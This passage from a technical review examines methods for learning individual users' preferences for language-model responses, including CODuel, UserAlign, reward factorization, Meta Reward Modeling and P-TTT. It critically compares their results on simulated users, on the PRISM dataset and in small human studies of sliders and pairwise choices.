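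The language model gpt-6-luna simulated the students. It made 16 choices for each pair of answers, covering both orders on the screen and both ways of labelling the answers A and B. Puech and colleagues turned these choices into probabilities and fitted rewards to them. They varied the order because the model tended to favour whichever answer came first. With the average bias, it would pick the first of two equally good answers about 56–62% of the time. Averaging removes this general bias, but not order effects that differ from pair to pair.

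The table gives the scores for three groups of 350 students, none of whom the researchers had used when designing the algorithm.

| Method | Eight written profiles | 350 mixes of traits | 350 mixes with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One pair of styles for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Learning each student from scratch | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
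| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best pair of styles for each student, in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Per-user linear oracle | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel removed 44–48% of random pairs' excess regret, which is 54–57% of the reduction the oracle achieved. The oracle uses the same features, but it knows all of a student's rewards and picks the best weights before the first question. A real system has to spend part of the session learning, so it can't be expected to match the oracle. In the group with eight profiles, random pairs fell short of the best possible pair by a total of about 2.2 units of reward per question, and CODuel reduced this to about 1.1. When two answers differ by 1 unit, the student has a 73% chance of choosing the better one.

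Most of CODuel's advantage over learning from scratch came from what it learned from earlier students. Removing the learned prior raised excess regret by 29–31%. The advantage grew as more students arrived, with excess regret per student 14–16% lower than learning from scratch in the first quarter of arrivals and 27–31% lower in the last. On the students used for development, looking ahead to later questions made no significant difference, and a single normal distribution worked as well as a mixture of groups. But the system does need to learn how much students vary. HierTS, a competing method that learns only the population's average, scored 23 on the eight profiles, below the 30 for learning from scratch.

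A prior from earlier students could also mislead the system about a student who doesn't resemble them. As a negative control, Puech and colleagues shuffled the labels of the six styles separately for each student. Each student's preferences stayed consistent, but one student's taste for proofs no longer predicted the next student's. CODuel's excess regret stayed within 1% of that of learning from scratch, even without the check in step 5, so this control doesn't show that the check is needed. The evidence for the check comes from a control with users who follow a formula. When their weights had no common pattern, CODuel without the check had 13% more excess regret than learning from scratch, while the full algorithm did about as well as learning from scratch.

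To check the simulated students, two of the researchers read the profile, the question and both answers for 204 comparisons and picked the answer that the student would prefer. The model agreed with them on 74.0% and 73.0% of comparisons, and they agreed with each other on 69.6%. The difference between the model's agreement with them and their agreement with each other could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the model, because its answer summarises 16 choices while each researcher chose once. A model can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still make many mistakes. If two people independently pick the right answer 81% of the time, they agree with each other on about 69% of comparisons, but a judge who is always right agrees with each of them on 81%, which is more than the model did.

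A bigger limitation is that this check only tests how well the model interprets a profile. The two researchers were not the students described, and one of them wrote the profiles. A real student who fits the description may want something else. The ranking of the methods doesn't seem to depend on using gpt-6-luna to play the students. With another model in that role, CODuel again had the lowest excess regret in all three groups, with scores of 53 to 59.

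### Finding the best response in a fixed pool

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower task, in which a model writes 20 responses to one prompt and the system has to find the one the user likes best. Its method, UserAlign, estimates the user's weights and tracks which other weights are still possible. It then shows the user the best response under its estimate next to the response that could beat it by the largest margin under any of the remaining weights. When that margin is small enough, UserAlign stops and returns its current favourite.

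UserAlign is fast because it assumes every choice is correct and discards all weights that disagree with it, so a single mistake can eliminate the true weights. Pădurean and colleagues assume that the reward gap never exceeds 3, which means a simulated user who follows the formula makes a mistake at least 5% of the time and has at most a 62% chance of making ten choices without one. Even so, UserAlign found better responses with such users than a version that allows for mistakes, which has a mathematical guarantee but rules out weights too slowly to be useful in ten questions. Mistakes probably do little harm in this task because users mostly make them when they like both responses about equally.

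The researchers repeated the test with 960 people recruited online, who chose either between food suggestions or between images. Some played a described persona and others followed their own taste. At the end, participants compared the selected response with the model's default response to the same prompt. The table shows how often they preferred the selected food suggestion.

| Selection method | Persona, 5 choices | Persona, 10 choices | Own taste, 5 choices | Own taste, 10 choices |
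|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 82.5% | 89.2% | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Estimate from random pairs | 71.7% | 78.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |

A response picked at random from the pool won only 44% of the time, so the choices clearly helped. For images chosen by people's own taste, UserAlign won 82.4% after 20 choices, compared with 79.2% for random pairs. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it is less clear how much UserAlign's way of choosing pairs adds. UserAlign also did somewhat better with personas than with people's own tastes, which suggests that playing a described person may make the task easier. UserAlign includes the response it currently ranks highest in every question, so many participants had probably already seen the final response and picked it. The test doesn't show whether the learned weights would help with a new prompt.

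### Learning while writing new responses

For each prompt, *T-POP*, by Qu and colleagues, writes two new responses at the same time, so it doesn't need a fixed pool. It picks the tokens of the first by their usual scores. For the second, it adds a bonus for tokens whose reward is uncertain, which makes that response differ from the first and from earlier responses. Once the learning phase ends, it writes a single response without the bonus.

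GPT-4o played users who each wanted responses to be creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. In tests with the user who wanted concise responses, a separate reward model's scores rose sharply over the first 20 choices and peaked after 40 to 60. They then stayed level or fell slightly, possibly because the user's reward network was overfitting. Across all four preferences, GPT-4o preferred the personalised response to the unmodified model's response in 94.2% of comparisons.

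*T-POP* did about as well as simply asking for the quality in the prompt, which won about 89% of comparisons on average. For concise responses, both methods averaged 88%. Matching the prompt is an achievement because *T-POP* had to work out the quality from choices, but a user who wants concise responses can just type "be concise". Learning from choices is more valuable for tastes that people can't easily put into words, which these simulated users didn't have. GPT-4o both gave the feedback and judged the results, so the win rate mainly shows that the system learned what GPT-4o considers creative or uplifting.

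### How many choices are enough?

| Method | Who chose | Number of choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPLe | Formula-obeying users with four weights | 20–40 | Estimate near the true weights |
| UserAlign | People choosing food suggestions | 5–10 | 79–89% wins against the default response |
| *T-POP* | GPT-4o with one desired quality | 40–60 | Highest reward score |
| CODuel | A language model playing students | 24, plus those of earlier students | 44–48% of random pairs' excess regret removed |

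UserAlign seems to need the fewest choices, but it starts again for every prompt, so ten prompts would take 50 to 100 choices. The other methods can apply what they have learned to the next prompt. AMPLe aims for accurate weights, which is harder than finding a good response because many different weights can favour the same response. CODuel's students make 24 choices each, but for the last student the system has also learned from 8,376 choices by earlier students. T-POP starts without data from earlier users and without ready-made features.

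AMPLe also needed up to twice as many choices when its simulated users made mistakes, and nobody knows which of these simulated users is closest to a real person in reliability. A fair comparison would have to run all four methods on the same users and prompts and measure the same outcome.

### What simulated users leave out

**Fatigue.** Puech and colleagues calculated all the choice probabilities in advance, so a simulated student's choice can't depend on earlier events in the session. The 24th choice is as careful as the first, although a person would have read roughly 7,000 words of tutoring by then. Such simulations can show that a method learns more from 24 choices than from ten, but not whether people would still be paying attention by the 24th.

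**Changing tastes.** A simulated student with fixed weights can't develop a taste for analogies after seeing several good ones. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) criticises research in this area for testing models against people's views as if they were settled, when they may still be changing. If preferences form during the session, the system has no fixed set of true weights to recover.

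All four methods learn from choices, so their tests with simulated users do not cover inconsistent slider use. To simulate a user with a slider, researchers would have to decide how much of the scale the user covers, how noisy the ratings are, and whether either changes during the session. The simulation would then contain only the inconsistencies they had thought of. A language model could move the slider instead, but it may use the scale quite differently from people.

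Language models that play different people often make the same choice. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), models playing individual personas said where they would click first in various tasks. Across all personas, they picked an average of 1.16 different options per task, and they matched real people only on tasks where almost everyone agreed. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports that the gap between real and simulated preferences grew as the material became more complex and nuanced. The models also accepted unfamiliar wording that real people complained about, which is a problem for testing preferences about writing style.

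In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) tried to create more varied simulated users without personas. They took ten reward models, each trained to predict which responses people prefer, and gave every simulated user a different weighted mix of them. They had 1,000 of these users pick the best of eight responses to each prompt. A majority picked the same response on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% when a single reward model was told to score the responses on behalf of 1,000 different personas. At least one user picked each of five or more responses on about 60% of prompts with the mixed models and about 30% with the personas.

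Zollo and colleagues use a single parameter to control how much the simulated users' preferences vary. At one extreme, the users resemble the ten original reward models, and at the other they all want nearly the same thing. More variety doesn't necessarily make the users more realistic. As a check, the researchers compared the users' answers to survey questions with those of real Americans. The users scored 0.839 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, higher than any language model in the original survey study. But the margin was small in the comparison with people earning less than $30,000, where the users scored 0.838 and ada, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.833. The score compares whole populations, so it can be high even if no simulated user resembles any real person. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users accurately model human behaviour.

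If simulated users are too similar, a prior learned from earlier users will look more useful than it would be with real people, and a new user will seem to need fewer questions. Puech and colleagues largely avoid this by writing different tastes into their simulated students' profiles. Differences between students account for 30–50% of the variation in how they score the six styles, while shared tastes account for only 7–13%. The benefit of personalisation in their benchmark therefore depends partly on how strongly the designers made the students disagree.

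## Tests on recorded feedback from real people

Researchers can use recorded feedback to measure how much real people disagree and to test whether a system can learn their differences from a few answers. PRISM is well suited to this because it links every rating to the person who gave it.

### What people did for PRISM

Kirk and colleagues recruited their 1,500 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, in late 2023. The British and American samples roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller studies covered other countries. All participants spoke English, and the full sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

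Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they want from a language model. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on the slider. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, writing two responses to each later message, and the participant rated both. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, or about five conversations and 46 ratings for each person recruited.

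The researchers told the models to keep responses within about 50 words, so that length wouldn't drive the ratings and participants wouldn't tire. PRISM therefore contains little evidence about who prefers long, detailed responses, although much personalisation research concerns that preference.

The survey asked participants how important qualities such as factuality and creativity are. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had mattered in their choice of model. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly. The topics and the available models may explain part of the mismatch, but a questionnaire completed in advance seems a poor substitute for feedback on actual responses.

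### From ratings to pairs

Most methods for estimating preferences need choices, so researchers convert the ratings into pairwise choices. If a participant rates four opening responses 82, 75, 40 and 38, each pair becomes a choice of the higher-rated response, which gives six choices. This removes differences in how participants use the rating scale.

The conversion also discards the size of the gap between ratings. The pair rated 82 and 38 counts the same as the pair rated 40 and 38, although a two-point gap may be accidental. Dropping pairs with small gaps helps, but it removes more data from people who use only a narrow part of the slider. The six choices are also not independent. If the participant overrates the first response, the error affects all three pairs that contain it.

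Each opening message yields six pairs and each later message yields one, so the average participant supplies about 45 pairs. About 32 of these come from just five opening messages. The rest compare two responses by the same model, which tend to be similar and to get similar ratings.

Participants also wrote their own messages, so different people rarely judged the same responses. If one participant prefers a cautious answer about abortion and another prefers a blunt answer about immigration, the data doesn't show whether they would prefer different answers to the same question.

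### Why a few shared weights need fewer answers

Forty-five pairs are far too few to train a whole reward model for one person, but they may be enough to estimate a few weights. Suppose the pairs are varied and the choices are close calls. The error in a predicted reward gap then has a variance of about

4 × number of weights / number of choices

With three weights and 48 choices, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error is 0.5. If the system predicts a gap of 1, or a 73% chance of picking the first response, the true chance is probably about 62% to 82%. With 1,000 weights, the same precision takes 16,000 choices. A good prior reduces the number of choices needed in both cases, but the larger model still needs far more data from each person.

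The three weights are useful only if the three functions learned from other people's data are good. If none of those functions measures humour, the system wouldn't learn that someone likes jokes, even from 16,000 choices.

### Four ways to use other people's answers

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, reward factorization, uses the weighted sum w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ, where the functions φ are the same for everyone and the weights w are specific to each user. They learn the functions from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, in which each filled cell records which response the user picked. Training starts with a singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in the table. It then adjusts the functions and weights together to fit the recorded choices. Doubling every function and halving every weight changes no prediction,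 so many combinations fit equally well. The researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights. For a new user, the system keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights, using logistic regression with a ridge penalty.

A user embedding is a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from a person's choices. The variational preference learning of Poddar and colleagues, or VPL, works this way:

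z = encoder(the user's choices)
r(response) = f(response, z)

The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so f can represent someone who likes detail only up to a point. Nothing has to be fitted for a new user, because the encoder runs on their choices. But the encoder must have learned from earlier users what a set of choices implies, and compressing the choices into z can lose information.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, return to the weighted sum but also learn where to start. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, begins with shared weights w₀ and takes one step for each new user:

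w = w₀ + α × sum over choices of (1 − P) × d

P is the probability of the user's choice under the starting weights w₀, d is the picked response's function scores minus the rejected one's, and α is the step size. Suppose w₀ is (1, 1) and the user picks a response that scores 1 higher on the first function and 1 lower on the second. The predicted gap is 0, so P is 0.5, and with α at 1 the new weights are (1.5, 0.5).

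To find good starting weights, the researchers split each earlier user's choices, using 10% to take the step and 90% to test the predictions after it. They then change w₀ and the functions to improve those predictions. The best starting weights are therefore the ones that a few answers can turn into good weights, and they may differ from the average user's weights. Training also emphasizes users whose choices the model still predicts badly after the step.

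The fourth method changes some of the reward model's own parameters for each user at the moment of use. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, call it preference-aligned test-time training, or P-TTT. It takes the model's internal activations at the end of each response the user picked (k⁺) and each one they rejected (k⁻), and updates a parameter matrix W:

W = W₀ + η × sum over choices of v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

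Here v is a direction that the model associates with high reward, and η is the step size. In a simplified model with a single layer, the reward of a new response with activations k changes by

c × sum over choices of (k⁺ − k⁻)·k

where c is a positive constant. A response gains reward if it resembles what the user picked more than what they rejected. With c at 1 and a single choice in which k⁺ is (1, 0) and k⁻ is (0, 1), a new response at (0.9, 0.2) gains 0.7 and one at (0.3, 0.8) loses 0.5.

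Wang and colleagues developed P-TTT because a simpler method had failed. That method put the user's earlier choices in the prompt and trained the reward model to use them. To test whether the model did use them, they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt, which reversed the correct prediction. The model's prediction changed in only 14% of cases, compared with 78% for P-TTT.

The earlier choices did affect the prompt-based model. On one dataset, they raised its accuracy on training examples from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new examples was only 53%. The model had apparently learned to recognise the training material without learning what the labels meant. Wang and colleagues tested models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, but larger models may handle the labels better.

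### Large gains on constructed preferences, small gains on real ones

Cai and colleagues tested their method on two sets of real judgments. They kept 1,287 participants from PRISM, with about six conversations each, then learned from half of each person's data and tested on the other half. The other dataset, Reddit TLDR, contains 40 annotators' choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Each new annotator supplied 50 choices.

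Wang and colleagues used only constructed preferences. In UF-P-2, one type of user always prefers the response rated higher for helpfulness, and the other always prefers the one rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds two more types. Their third dataset is PersonalLLM, in which Zollo and colleagues' simulated users score responses with different mixes of reward models.

The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly. The pooled model is a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on everyone's choices. LoRe is a 2025 method that, like reward factorization, uses a weighted sum. The two rows with real preferences cover people whose data the researchers had not used to train the shared model.

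| Dataset | Preferences | Feedback per user | Pooled | LoRe | VPL | Meta Reward Modeling | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real | About 3 conversations | 64.2 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 64.9 | – |
| Reddit TLDR | Real | 50 choices | 67.8 | 68.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 | – |
| UF-P-2 | Constructed | 4 choices | 49.9 | – | 50.2 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| UF-P-4 | Constructed | 4 choices | 58.4 | – | 57.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
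| PersonalLLM | Constructed | 4 choices | 48.8 | – | 50.1 | 58.2 | 61.3 |

Most of the gain from personalisation disappears on feedback from real people. Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model by about 20 percentage points of accuracy on UF-P-2 but by only 0.7 on PRISM, where LoRe and VPL did slightly worse than the pooled model. Cai and colleagues also report 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit TLDR with a newer underlying reward model, but the pooled model appears to have used the older one, so comparing it with those figures would overstate the benefit of personalisation.

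The pooled model's accuracy helps explain the difference. On UF-P-2 it is no better than guessing, as we would expect if the two types of user disagree on nearly every test pair, so any information about the user is very useful. On PRISM the pooled model is right 64% of the time, so people share many preferences, and a personal model can improve only on the other 36%. Part of that 36% is also unpredictable, because real people, unlike the constructed users, make inconsistent choices.

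Cai and colleagues attribute the small gains to having little feedback from each person. This is plausible for PRISM, where three conversations about religion, work and immigration may reveal little about what someone wants from a fourth about cooking. The Reddit results suggest that scarcity isn't the whole explanation. For annotators whose choices were part of the training data, Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model by 0.9 points with either 100 or 150 choices per person. However, people who judge summaries of strangers' posts may not have strong personal preferences about them.

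Another result suggests that the personal part is small. With one shared function, a positive user weight scales the rewards but can't change which response ranks higher, so personal rankings need at least two functions. Cai and colleagues found only a slight improvement from adding a second function, and almost none from adding more. Accuracy for new users did rise as they supplied more examples, so the adaptation has some effect.

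A small average gain could hide large gains for a few people with unusual tastes. Cai and colleagues looked at the users whom the system predicted worst and concluded that some users' preferences are much harder to learn than others'. On PRISM, accuracy averaged 38% for the worst tenth of new users, 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half. But luck alone could produce these figures. If the system predicted everyone with a true accuracy of 65%, and each person had ten independent test pairs, the same three groups would average 37%, 44% and 53%. The average participant may have had about 20 test pairs, but pairs that share a response aren't independent, so the effective number is lower. These results don't establish that anyone in PRISM has tastes that the system can't learn.

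The small gain on PRISM is consistent with the PRISM-X experiment, in which returning participants liked individually tuned models only slightly more than a pooled one. There is no comparable evidence for P-TTT because Wang and colleagues did not test it on real people's preferences.

### Real prompts with simulated judgments

Shenfeld and colleagues' results on PRISM also look much better. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, reward factorization had a 10–15% higher area under the ROC curve than a pooled model. This area is the chance that the system scores a randomly drawn preferred response above a randomly drawn rejected one. After five answers, the personalised responses won 77% of comparisons with ordinary responses, compared with 62% for responses based on instructions that participants had written for themselves.

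But the judgments in this test came from language models. Reward factorization needs many users to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants never did. So the researchers kept the prompts and profiles and had language models play the participants, producing 50 judgments for each prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that the participants' own tastes are as easy to learn.

Their other dataset is also simulated, with 84 users who each have two traits, such as a preference for concise or verbose responses. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as reward factorization to do equally well on this dataset. After 10 answers, VPL's responses won 80% of comparisons with the original model's, compared with 83% for reward factorization. Yet in Cai and colleagues' test on real PRISM ratings, VPL was no better than the pooled model, so success with simulated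 users is a poor guide to success with real ones.

### People judging the adapted responses

Reward factorization did better when real people judged its output. In the test with 28 volunteers, people preferred the adapted response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The system had learned the shared functions entirely from simulated users, so at least some of what it learned carried over to real people.

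The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 comparisons were independent. This suggests the benefit varied considerably between volunteers, and that some may have gained nothing.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with a different method in *FSPO*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on more than a million synthetic preferences, with each user's earlier choices in the prompt. For new synthetic users, the trained model's win rate over the original model rose from 66% with one earlier choice to 83% with eight. The researchers then tested it with 50 people and 11 questions. Participants made some choices, then compared personalised responses with others without knowing which was which. They preferred the personalised response 68% of the time over the original model's response, and 72% of the time over the response of a model fine-tuned to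 imitate the training responses.

Both studies show that people preferred the new responses, but neither shows how much of the improvement came from personalisation. In their tests with synthetic users, Singh and colleagues included a model trained on everyone's preferences with a standard method. It beat the original model 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the personalised model. The pooled model therefore achieved roughly two thirds of the personalised model's advantage over an even split without using any information about the individual user. The human study did not include a pooled model, so a similar share of the advantage in its 68% result could have been achieved without personalisation.

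The study with 28 volunteers has the same weakness, since it included neither a pooled model nor responses adapted to another volunteer.

FSPO also relies on earlier choices in the prompt, the approach that failed the label-swapping test. But its win rate rose steadily with more choices, which suggests that it does use them, perhaps because the model is larger and had far more training data. Swapping the labels in its prompt would test directly whether it uses them.

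### Predicting when people want their memories used

Personal information can improve predictions even if everyone has the same weights. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 people judged answers to their own questions. Each participant ran a prompt in their ChatGPT account that produced a profile and a list of recent questions, and then added events from the past month. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine of these memories and had one model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) write one answer with them and one without. Participants compared the two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

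Participants did not generally prefer the answers that used their memories. When the model was told to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory in 39% of comparisons and the one without in 42%, and rated the rest about the same. When it was told to use memories as much as possible, the split was 35% to 49%. Answers with memory were slightly ahead, at 43% to 41%, only when the model was told to use memories cautiously.

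One participant asked when to block out time for a presentation due the next day. The answer with memory scheduled the work around noon, because the participant's profile listed that as their most productive time. The participant rated the answer without memory as much better, but gave no reason.

The researchers selected the 15 questions per participant for which memory changed the answer most, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. The results varied by model. With the ordinary instruction, people preferred GPT-5.2's and Claude's answers with memory more often than not, but preferred Gemini's answers without memory by almost two to one.

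The researchers then tried to predict the choices. They gave a language model examples of participants' judgments, and it proposed features that might explain them. One run produced 12 features, three of them about memory, such as whether an answer assumes more about the user than the memories justify. The researchers used logistic regression to fit a single set of weights for all participants. They tested the predictions on the 291 clear preferences, where participants had called one answer "much better", because slight preferences were less consistent when people repeated their judgments. All predictions were for participants whose choices were not used in training.

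| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always pick the answer without memory | 55.0% |
| Language model judge | 58.1% |
| Language model judge with written criteria | 59.6% |
| Learned weights, memory features only | 62.5% |
| Learned weights, other features only | 67.0% |
| Learned weights, all features | 72.8% |

The language model judge did poorly partly because it overvalued personalisation. It picked the answer with memory in 67% of comparisons when its verdicts from both presentation orders were combined, while the participants picked it in 45%. A system that uses such a judge in place of users would learn to mention personal details more often than people want.

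The learned weights clearly did better than the judge, but the 55% baseline makes the task look harder than it was. People usually preferred Claude's answers with memory and Gemini's without. A rule that always picked the version people usually preferred from each model, with or without memory, would have been right about 64% of the time. The learned weights beat this rule for all three models, and most of the extra correct predictions were for GPT-5.2's answers. The two largest weights were for more headings and greater length, so much of what the system learned concerns presentation.

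The system uses these same weights for every user to judge whether an answer makes good use of that user's question and memories. Each participant gave only about three clear preferences, too few to estimate 12 weights for one person, and the study doesn't test whether individual weights would do better. The shared weights improved on the language model judge by 13 points, while personal weights in PRISM improved on a pooled model by less than one point. The datasets and baselines are too different for a direct comparison, but a developer with a few judgments from each of many users may gain more at first by learning what those users have in common.

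## Experiments in which people use choices and sliders

Bo and colleagues compared a control slider, pairwise choices and ordinary prompting with the same 14 people. Each participant used a chatbot for four tasks: shopping for a gift, planning a holiday, finding a restaurant and choosing recipes. Each task involved one dimension, such as budget versus luxury for gifts, and participants first rated where they stood on each dimension from 1 to 10. They used a different version of the chatbot for each task, stopping when they were satisfied or had spent more than five minutes.

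- **Slider.** The participant set the strength from −100 to 100 and could change it at any time.
- **Calibration.** Before the conversation, the participant made two or three choices that brought two strengths closer together, and the program then used their average.
- **Inference.** The program estimated the strength from the participant's messages. For example, a complaint that the suggested gifts were too expensive moved the setting toward budget.
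- **Prompting only.** The participant had to put any preference into words.

The researchers scored each response by its similarity to Yelp reviews, as in their tests without users.

| Version | Correlation of output with self-rating | Correlation of output with setting | Setting on same side as self-rating | Average error of setting, in points | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.46 | 0.54 | 86% | 27.8 | 6 people |
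| Calibration | 0.59 | 0.04 | 86% | 41.4 | 3 people |
| Inference | 0.26 | 0.40 | 57% | 50.1 | 5 people |
| Prompting only | 0.11 | – | – | – | Nobody |

Calibration produced the output that best matched people's self-ratings, which seems to favor a few choices over a slider, but the calibrated setting had almost no correlation with the output. For example, one participant, P2, wanted luxury gifts, but P2's choices led to a setting of −75, strongly toward budget. P2 had to keep asking for things like designer options, and those requests moved the output toward P2's taste despite the setting.

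The calibration procedure makes such errors hard to undo. Suppose it starts with strengths of −100 and 100. If the user slightly prefers the first response, the second strength moves to the midpoint, 0. Another slight preference for the first response moves it to −50, and the average of the two strengths is then −75. After the first choice, the procedure can no longer reach a positive setting. A Bayesian update would have kept some probability on positive settings.

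Inference had a different weakness: even a neutral question could move the setting, because neutral wording counted a third as much as negative wording toward a dissatisfaction score. The program multiplied that score by a direction, which was always one end of the dimension or the other. For comparison with the errors in the table, a setting of 0 for everyone would be wrong by about 56 points on average if self-ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 10 and converted to the slider's scale. Inference was hardly better, with an average error of 50 points, while participants who set the slider themselves roughly halved the error.

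### How much 14 people can show

Each correlation in the first column includes several responses from the same conversation. Participants averaged six turns with the slider and 4.57 after calibration, or about 84 and 64 responses in total. The researchers report p < 0.001 for both correlations, which is possible only if they counted each response as a separate data point. But each participant gave only one self-rating per task, and consecutive responses about gifts tend to be similar.

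If we count each conversation once and leave the correlations unchanged, the 95% intervals are −0.09 to 0.80 for the slider, 0.09 to 0.85 for calibration and −0.45 to 0.61 for prompting. These intervals are probably too wide, since six responses measure a conversation better than one. Even so, they overlap so much that we can't tell whether the slider or calibration works better, and the advantage of either over prompting is uncertain. The researchers tested whether each correlation differed from zero but report no test of the difference between versions.

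Using self-ratings as the truth causes another problem. Two of the 14 participants first set the slider on the opposite side from their own rating. They may have misunderstood the slider, or they may generally like cheap things but want an expensive gift for this person, in which case the slider was right and the rating was wrong. The slider's error may also be low partly because people answered nearly the same question twice within an hour. Both the slider and the rating ask them to place themselves on a line between the same two ends.

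The baseline was weak, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. Their prompting version used a model with 9 billion parameters and gave people no help in describing their preferences. They also dropped the first two turns of the prompting and inference conversations, to give these versions time to adapt. This seems fair, but it means we can learn little from the comparison about first responses, where a preset slider should help most.

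Participants' opinions of the versions differed much less than the correlations did. Their ratings of satisfaction, perceived control and willingness to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly from those for prompting. The researchers then defined each person's favourite as the version they were most willing to use again, and nobody's favourite was the prompting version. If all four versions were equally popular and nobody gave tied ratings, the chance of this would be about 2%.

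That is some evidence that most people would like one of the alternatives. People were also significantly more satisfied with their favourite than with prompting. This is weaker evidence, because picking the best of several ratings favours whatever a person happened to rate highly that day, and people who rate a version highly on one question tend to do so on the next.

### Difference sliders against choices

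The robot experiments by Wilde and colleagues compare difference sliders with choices that include an "about equal" button.

They began with simulated drivers whose preferences depended on ten features. For each method they ran 284 simulations, combining 71 sets of weights with four levels of caution in using the slider. They measured the alignment between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when the estimated weights are in exactly the right proportions and 0 when the two are unrelated. After 20 questions selected by information gain, alignment was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with choices. A table in the appendix gives slightly different figures, 0.90 and 0.79, and shows that the slider reached 0.81 after ten questions, about the same as choices after 20.

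Sliders also raised alignment from 0.64 to 0.75 when the questions were random, so their advantage didn't depend on carefully chosen questions. But the simulated drivers answered more consistently than people do. The noise in their slider answers had a standard deviation of 0.1, while the researchers used 0.35 for real people. With noise of 0.3, sliders still gave better alignment, but sliders and choices predicted new answers about equally well.

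The simulated choices may also have been less informative than real ones. The researchers modelled a choice as a slider with three positions. Noise aside, a simulated driver therefore answers "about equal" unless the gap between the options is at least half of their range. Many people could tell apart options closer than that. In defence of the comparison, the researchers note that this version of choice learned faster on an easier driving task than the version in an earlier paper, and that choices without the "about equal" button did slightly worse.

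They then asked people to train a robot arm to serve a drink. Participants watched pairs of videos online and considered five factors, such as which drink the robot served and whether it passed behind a pan or over it. In the first experiment, 18 people answered ten random choice questions, ten random slider questions and ten slider questions selected by information gain. In the second, 14 people answered ten choice and ten slider questions, all selected by information gain. After each set, participants rated the movement that the system predicted would suit them best.

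| Measure | Choices, random | Slider, random | Slider, selected (first study) | Choices, selected | Slider, selected (second study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of new slider answers | −51.2 | −36.2 | −29.7 | −46.0 | −28.8 |
| Liking for the movement, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The log-likelihood measures how much probability the system assigned to ten further answers, and higher is better. Training on sliders scored clearly higher than training on choices in both experiments (p < 0.001). However, all ten answers were slider answers. Choices provide little evidence of how far a person drags a slider, so a system trained on them may correctly predict which movement the person prefers and still score badly because it predicts the wrong distance.

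The size of the scores supports this concern. If they are natural logarithms and each of the slider's 21 positions counts separately, a system that assigned every position equal probability would score −30.4. The systems trained on selected slider questions scored barely better, and those trained on choices scored much worse. Confident errors can produce such scores even when many predictions are good, so the scores don't show how often either system correctly predicted which movement a person preferred.

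Wilde and colleagues discuss the problem in an appendix. For the first experiment, they trained each system on only seven questions and tested it on three slider answers and three choices. Slider training still predicted better than choice training with random questions (p < 0.05). The format of the test is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, but half of the test still consisted of slider answers, and they don't report results for the choices separately. The most useful test for personalisation would measure only how often each system predicts the preferred option in new pairs.

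Better prediction didn't lead to a movement that people liked significantly more. With random questions, people liked the movement learned from choices slightly better. The researchers suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good movement, since most average ratings were around 4 out of 5. In their simulation, too, choices with selected questions already achieved 97% of the possible reward, so more accurate weights could improve the chosen movement only slightly. Accurate weights would matter more if the system had to rank mediocre options or handle a new situation.

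People rated choices easier than sliders, by 4.5 to 3.8 in the first experiment and 4.6 to 3.6 in the second. They didn't find sliders more expressive, although sliders are meant to show how strong a preference is. Before the experiment, the researchers had participants fill in a form with their preference on each of the five factors, to encourage consistent answers. This probably made both methods look more reliable than they would be with people who hadn't thought about their preferences beforehand.

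### Sliders for revising a text

A writer who moves a control slider can see at once whether the text has improved, so the system doesn't need to predict anything. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a tool that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. The word "funny" can become a slider, "3 paragraphs" a counter and "add a table" an on-off switch. For a slider, the tool compares the model's predictions with and without the phrase:

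log-probability of next token = log-probability without phrase + λ × (log-probability with phrase − log-probability without phrase)

The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 it works like an ordinary prompt. Higher values exaggerate its effect, up to the slider's maximum of 3. If "funny" doubles a word's probability, setting λ to 2 multiplies it by four before rescaling.

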